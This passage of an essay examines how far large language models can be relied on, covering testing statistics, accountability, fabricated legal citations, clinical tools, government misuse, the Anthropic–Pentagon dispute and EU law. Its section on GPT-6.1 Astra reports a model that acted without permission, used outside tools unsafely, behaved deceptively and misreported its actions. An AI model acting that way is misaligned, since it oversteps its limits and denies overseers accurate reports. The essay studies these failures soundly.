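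A single average is not enough, though. Bender cites a 2023 study in which Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions based on discredited racial formulas in medicine, five times each. Every chatbot repeated discredited racial ideas in some of its answers. Those models are old, but an average can still hide errors concentrated in one group. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and all its errors fall on a group that makes up 5% of patients, that group's error rate is 20%.

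Being dependable also takes more than getting the right result. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests found the model better at complex tasks but worse at staying within limits set by users. It could carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

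The improvement and the fault may be connected, since a model that persists with a task may also take unauthorised steps to finish it. The model had become less "lazy", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and preventing unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the press accounts give no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how much worse the model was. Still, the case shows that a system can become more capable and less dependable at the same time. It supports judging systems by measurement, but evaluators could easily measure the wrong thing. A test that counted only completed tasks might have shown only improvement. Because the model sometimes misreported its actions, anyone measuring its behaviour would also need an independent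 log of them.

### Cases that no test covered

Measured reliability applies only to the kinds of case tested. Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true error rate on such cases were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate on such cases is no higher than about 1%.

This holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Now suppose that 10% of live cases are of a kind missing from the trials, and that the system fails on 20% of those. The overall error rate can then reach

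0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

More testing of the same kind hardly helps. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for familiar cases would fall to 0.1%, but the overall failure rate could still be 2.1%.

Drawing the trials at random from live cases would be much better. About 30 of 300 would then be of the missing kind, and the system would have only a 0.1% chance (0.8^30) of getting all 30 right. But random sampling can miss rarer kinds. If a kind makes up one case in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 random cases won't include any, and a new disease won't be in the records at all.

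Understanding still matters for such cases. Test scores alone wouldn't be enough to predict how LOOK-UP or EQUATION, the imaginary systems that predict how far objects fall, would handle a new case. But somebody who knew that EQUATION ignores air friction could predict that it would do well with a stone and badly with a feather.

In this example, it is the user's understanding of the system that helps. A user who had heard only that EQUATION "understands gravity" could have been wrongly confident about the feather. One aim Chen and colleagues describe is to help people answer "what if things had been different?" questions about a machine's performance.

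A system's understanding of its subject could also help if it lets the system recognise strange cases and pass them to a person. If the system in the invented example passed on a random 80% of the untested kind of case, the overall error rate would be at most 1.3%, not counting the person's errors. Testers can measure this ability by planting strange cases, but they can plant only those they have thought of.

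People who judge systems only by their reliability should change their minds if systems with equal test records failed at different rates in new conditions, and researchers could predict which would fail by looking inside them. The taxi networks provide a little evidence of this, since the one with the most consistent map performed best when there were detours.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

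For some decisions, even a perfect forecast of the error rate might not be enough. A defendant or an asylum seeker may want more than a high probability that the decision is right. The argument runs:

1. When an institution punishes someone or refuses them protection, it owes them reasons, and someone must take responsibility for those reasons.
2. Nobody can hold an LLM responsible.
3. So a person must make such decisions, even if an LLM would be right more often.

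Schrier connects this with Smith's idea of stakes, saying that ethical and legal accountability requires some stake in the outcome. A judge who jails innocent people can lose her reputation, while an LLM has nothing to lose. Bender also insists that accountability rest with people, and that those affected have some recourse.

However, the conclusion needs another premise, because one party can be responsible for a decision that another made. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The airline's liability did not depend on an employee having written the false statement. But money can compensate for a mistake about an air fare more easily than for a year wrongly spent in prison, so a defendant has a stronger claim than an airline customer to have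 someone examine the reasons for a decision beforehand.

An LLM can write out reasons, but they may have little to do with how it reached its answer. People also invent reasons afterwards. An appeal court can examine a judge's stated reasons without knowing what went on in her mind, and it could examine an LLM's text in the same way. But a judge's reasons also commit her in later cases, because lawyers can ask her to apply the same reasoning or explain why she won't. There is no such commitment behind the reasons an LLM writes if its answer changes with the wording of the question.

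Requiring an official to sign off on a decision doesn't guarantee that the official makes it. People often adopt a machine's answer, so the official may approve it without thinking and serve only to take the blame. A legal duty of human review can't prevent this unless the official has the time and information to disagree.

Keeping the decision with a person may also make it less accurate. Suppose officials wrongly refuse five of every 100 genuine asylum claims and an LLM would wrongly refuse two. Leaving the decision to officials would then deny protection to three more of every 100 genuine claimants. One might accept the extra errors in a court but not in a radiology department, where the patient mostly wants the right answer.

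As a compromise, the official and the LLM could assess each claim separately, with a second official reviewing the claims on which they disagree. If their errors were independent, both would refuse only one genuine claim in 1,000. In practice their errors would probably overlap, and the second official would also make mistakes.

Accuracy figures can't refute a belief about what institutions owe people, but other evidence could weaken the case for having a person make each decision. Researchers could compare cases where an LLM makes the decision and an institution answers for it with cases where an official decides. If people in the LLM cases understood the reasons just as well and got mistakes overturned just as often, it would be harder to say what they had lost by not dealing with an official.

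### Reliance and trust

Philosophers often distinguish reliance from trust. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work, while trusting a person also involves expecting them to take one's interests seriously or to honour a commitment. For example, a person is annoyed when her alarm clock fails but feels let down when a friend who promised to wake her forgets. By this distinction, the "over-trust" that researchers measure is mostly excessive reliance.

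Trust is one way people deal with cases that no test covered. A patient can't know how her doctor would treat a new disease, but she can expect the doctor to try, and to call a colleague if the doctor needs help. Mitchell believes that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. If so, a patient can't expect a chatbot to do the same out of concern for her, and she needs evidence that it stops and asks for help, which GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to do.

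For some purposes, people may want trust for its own sake. Chen and colleagues mention the "artificial empathy paradox", in which sympathetic words lose value once users realise an AI produced them. Making the chatbot more accurate would not solve this problem for someone who wants a therapist to care about her, but the problem matters little to someone who only wants a reminder to take a pill.

People can also trust the organisation that provides a system. A hospital can promise to test its chatbot, to tell patients when staff use it and to put mistakes right. Patients can then hold the hospital to those promises, even if they rely on the chatbot itself without trusting it.

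## How courts, hospitals, governments and armed forces have relied on these systems

Courts have left a much fuller record of reliance on LLMs than hospitals, ministries or armies have. This is because courts hold lawyers responsible for the contents of documents they sign, whoever drafted them, the other side has every reason to check, and a judge usually explains in public who did what when something goes wrong.

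### Invented cases in court filings

In the best-known example, two lawyers in New York filed a brief in 2023 that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Neither the court nor the opposing lawyer could find seven of the cases, and the court ordered the lawyers to produce them. According to an appendix to the English High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), one of the lawyers then asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases instead of looking for them, and gave the court the result. The summaries could not show that the cases were real, because a system that can generate a plausible case can just as easily generate a plausible summary of it.

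Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, around 90% from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 Charlotin had identified 1,398. The latest exact count is 2,184 as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026), which took the figures from the database.

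These figures average about five new entries a day in both periods of 2026, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025. The total is still rising fast, but it seems to have stopped accelerating. We can't use it to calculate how often LLMs mislead lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with them. It also leaves out every invented case that a lawyer caught before filing or that no judge noticed.

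*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people in the database represented themselves. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), provisionally classes 64% of its 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have no help other than a chatbot, and is badly placed to check its answers. A woman who appealed against a tax penalty in 2023 cited nine decisions that did not exist, and then asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine. She hadn't known that anyone can look up judgments on free public websites.

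Many lawyers pay for research tools that search a legal database before answering, but these tools make mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33%. Even at 17%, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have an 84% chance (1 − 0.83^10) of receiving at least one faulty answer. The tools may have improved since the study, but Charlotin's entries for April 2026 still include American lawyers fined by judges after using CoCounsel or LexisNexis products, which are made for legal research.

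### The Ayinde judgment

In June 2025, the High Court dealt jointly with two cases involving false citations. In the first, a barrister still in training, who represented a homeless man suing Haringey council in London, cited five cases that do not exist. She denied using AI, and the court never established where the cases had come from. In the second, a businessman was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank. His side cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist, and he admitted finding the citations partly with AI tools.

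Several people could have caught the errors in each case. The law centre that had hired the trainee did not normally check a barrister's citations. The businessman's solicitor relied on his client's research, which the court called extraordinary. A barrister who read the papers advised against the application but did not point out that the cited cases were fake. One of the fake decisions carried the name of the judge who was about to read it. The council's solicitor exposed the first set of citations by trying to look them up, and a judicial assistant exposed the second set the same way.

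In the judges' view, freely available chatbots are not capable of reliable legal research. They explain in a footnote that these models predict which words come next from patterns in their training data, and that this design leads to false information. They also quote a 2023 warning from the solicitors' regulator that language models "do not have a concept of ‘reality’".

Lawyers must check an AI tool's research against an authoritative source, and the court says this is no different from their responsibility for a trainee's work. Trainees understand a good deal of law, so the duty to check would have been the same if the judges had believed that ChatGPT did too.

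A tax tribunal had suggested that people could reduce the danger by telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court did not think this would materially reduce the risk, and said the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source. The court cited no experiments to support this view, but tuning can leave a model overconfident, so an answer is only weak evidence that a case exists, and looking up the case takes a minute.

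Penalties have become harsher since. The trainee and the law centre each had to pay £2,000 towards the council's costs, and the court referred the lawyers to their regulators. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing anyone before it. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026), her submissions included invented cases, invented paragraphs in real judgments, and real judgments that contradicted her argument. A quick search would have exposed many of these errors, but probably not the contradictory judgments, because someone has to read a judgment to see that it contradicts the argument.

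### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges have also relied on AI-generated text that contained errors. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. His order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, misquoted the law and relied on statements by people who were not real, according to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to draft it. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a decision in a securities case after an intern had used ChatGPT.

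According to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025), both judges said the drafts had gone out without the usual review. In a letter quoted in Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025), Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight". He described Perplexity as a drafting assistant that had only gathered public information about the case. A second clerk now has to review every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of each case cited.

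On this account, the tool was ordinary and the people who skipped a step were at fault. That is partly right, since his chambers normally checked citations. But that step was meant to catch rare mistakes by trained clerks. Once a draft can include invented witnesses, a court needs to review every draft.

In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned a later order by Wingate in the same case and gave the case to another judge. One of its reasons was that he had deleted the invented facts from his first order without explaining why the order should stand without them. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) includes a remark that the district court, or "perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to satisfy a policy agenda. The remark is probably sarcastic, though read literally it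 attributes a motive to the software. The appeals court held the judge responsible in any case.

Other errors have ended up in legal decisions. Charlotin's database records that in May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order against a criminal defendant, Hannah Payne, because both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on invented cases. In April a court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award for a similar reason. Everyone else relied on the judge and the arbitrator as the human reviewers, but no one was assigned to review their work except on appeal.

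The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, the office says judges are accountable for all work they do with AI. Judge Goddard, who uses AI for some first drafts, warned in the same article that new assistants may have learned to write with it at law school and assume this is acceptable.

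### A safety net in Nairobi and a wrong record in London

Most of the medical experiments described so far used written cases, but *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* followed real patients. Penda Health, which runs 24-hour clinics in Nairobi, first tried software with fixed decision trees. It gave reminders about some common conditions but could not handle the variety of problems patients brought. An early LLM assistant seemed to improve care, but Penda wanted one that intervened at the right moments without tiring clinicians with warnings.

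*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluates a version of AI Consult that runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to look at a red warning but may then ignore it. The study compared visits by clinicians with and without the tool, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent doctors looked for errors in a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

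This is among the best evidence that an LLM can help in ordinary care, but it has limits. The doctors judged only the records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may make their decisions look better than they were. Patients in the two groups did not report significantly different recoveries. Staff at OpenAI, which made the underlying model, helped write the study. Penda also worked hard to persuade its clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that only installed it might benefit less.

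The order of work may explain much of AI Consult's success. The clinician makes her own decision first, and the system then reviews it. If it misses an error, the patient is usually no worse off than without the review. In the trial with doctors in Pakistan, by contrast, the doctors could read the model's diagnosis before settling on their own, and a wrong one lowered their scores. Penda only had to find out whether the warnings were right often enough for clinicians to keep reading them, not whether the model understood malaria.

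A doctors' practice in London used an LLM to write summaries, which a member of staff then checked. In July 2025 Fortune reported that one of the practice's patients had received an invitation to an eye test for diabetics, although he had never had diabetes. The tool had added the disease to his record, along with suspected heart disease and the address of a hospital in a place called "Health City".

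The practice called this a one-off human error. A member of staff reviewing the summary had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the wrong version, so the error still entered the record. The patient came to no serious harm, but a false diagnosis of diabetes could do much more damage if a doctor relied on it in an emergency. One case cannot show how often such summaries are wrong.

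### A consultant's report and a list of contracts

Governments have sometimes received an LLM's errors in work they paid contractors to do. The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

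Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version of the report, published that October, disclosed that the team had used a tool based on GPT-4o. The government said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true if the recommendations rested on other evidence. But officials had bought the report partly for its authority, and when the references are fictitious, readers can't tell which other claims anyone checked.

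Checks at Deloitte and the department both missed an invented book in the report, and an outsider who happened to know the literature caught it. The report was about automatic penalties for people who depend on benefits, few of whom could have spotted a made-up book.

In June 2025, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that US officials had used an LLM to help look for contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that had a model read Department of Veterans Affairs contracts and label the dispensable ones "munchable". The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It had the model judge whether the department's own staff could do the work instead, but supplied no information about the staff.

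The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who looked at the list should have suspected an error from the repeated figure alone. Lavingia told ProPublica that mistakes were inevitable and that nobody should simply do what his program recommended. The department said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research, but this doesn't prove that it cancelled them because of the label.

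An excellent lawyer who received only the first few pages of the contract, and knew nothing about the department's workforce, would also have had to guess, so this failure had little to do with whether an LLM can understand a contract. The lawyer would probably have refused or asked for the rest of the contract, but the program recorded whatever the model produced. Whoever designed the task assumed the model would supply what the instructions left out.

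### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

People argued about what an LLM should do for the armed forces before any court had to decide whether one had gone wrong there. During negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic insisted that its Claude models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

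On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* says the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The armed forces kept using Anthropic's Claude. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that Claude was supporting the bombing campaign in Iran.

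According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic objected partly because it considered today's models not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely on their own. Better models could in principle overcome that objection. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is different, because more accurate monitoring of citizens would increase the threat to their privacy.

The Pentagon responded that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate, and that the forces must be free to use any technology they buy for any lawful purpose. It did not claim that Claude was reliable enough. It also said it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. This is a concern about the supplier's reliability, since the company might change the product, and a commander can plan for a known error rate more easily than for such a change.

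Two courts then reached different results on different legal grounds. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the company had no hidden access to models already installed in national security systems, and wrote that its technology was no riskier than "any other ‘black box’ artificial intelligence model", as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. She also pointed out that only days before Hegseth called the company a risk, he had considered forcing it to supply its models.

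On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another rule. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Anthropic said that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the contract allowed. The judges considered this enough to justify the designation, whatever the company's reasons.

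Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely choose targets. That would be hard to establish by testing, because an enemy will deliberately create cases unlike those in any test, whereas hospital patients don't disguise their symptoms to defeat the software. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and its effect depends largely on what counts as appropriate.

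### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Understanding isn't part of the definition, which would distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, the imaginary predictors of falling objects, only by whether they infer anything. For permitted systems, the strictest duties depend on what the system is for. Systems intended for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, examining asylum claims or helping judges research the law are generally high-risk, but the same model is not when it is used to suggest recipes. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

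Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system

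Organisations that use such a system must also give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which it defines partly by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. That is close to a definition of general intelligence, but the Act draws no conclusion about minds from it. Breadth matters because a fault in a model that many companies build on can spread to all of them. The extra duties for the most powerful models concern the risks those models pose.

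The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is older than these models. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a contract or consent allows such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

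The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee click "approve" on every decision. European regulators responded that the employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to make a contract.

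In September 2026, California banned employers from relying on AI alone to decide to fire someone. The ban would cover a crude scoring program as well as the most capable LLM, but it would not protect an employee fired by a foolish manager who used no software.

These laws could all stay as they are whether or not LLMs understand language. They do need the people who review a system's output to review it well.

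### Whether human review works

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that they can. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, as Article 22 does. Others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others demand that their oversight be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that this is mistaken:

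1. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and can't reliably tell the two apart.
2. A requirement of human oversight therefore doesn't remove the dangers of a faulty algorithm.
3. But it makes the algorithm look safe, so governments adopt systems that they would otherwise have had to reject.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

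The first step draws on research into earlier algorithms, but the experiments with LLMs have had similar results. The fourth describes several of the cases above quite well. The judge in Mississippi and the practice in London, for example, both blamed human error for something software had made up. Green also says that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green*, a notice from his university about an interview with the Financial Times). An official with eight hours for 120 decisions has four minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can read only 24 and has to sign the other 96 unread.

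Defenders of human review can reply that Green sets the wrong standard. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors is better than none, provided that she doesn't introduce as many of her own. She can also hear an objection that the system had no way to record, and someone has to answer to the person affected. Article 14 tries to address Green's first point by placing duties on the company that designs the system, not just on the official who uses it. Those duties don't apply yet, so it is too early to say they have failed.

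The best evidence for this reply comes from the courts. In the Ayinde case, the council's solicitor caught the errors. He had a source independent of the machine, a strong motive to find fault, and no pressure to agree with his opponents. Rudge had similar advantages with the Deloitte report. Most of the people who missed the errors were involved in producing the documents, and each could assume that someone else had checked. So perhaps the legal test should be whether the human reviewer could consult something other than the machine and had a reason to disagree with it, rather than just whether a human was involved.

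The public record makes outsiders look better at catching errors than they are, because it contains only errors that somebody eventually found. It also omits every error that a careful clerk corrected before anyone else saw it, so insiders may be better than they look. Most of the recorded errors were also unusually easy to prove. An official can look up whether a court case exists, but she can't look up whether an asylum seeker's fear is well founded. She would have to repeat the whole assessment to check that, so the system would save her no time.

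Green wants the burden of proof to move from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification and approve or reject it. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the reviewers and let the algorithms decide.

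This would slow down useful systems along with harmful ones. Penda might have waited years for permission to install a tool that seems to have prevented errors from its first months. But Penda did roughly what Green asks. It tested how its clinicians responded to the warnings and changed the design when an earlier version did not suit them. An asylum office could run a similar test by planting known errors in its reviewers' cases before relying on the reviewers. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum share of those errors that reviewers must catch.
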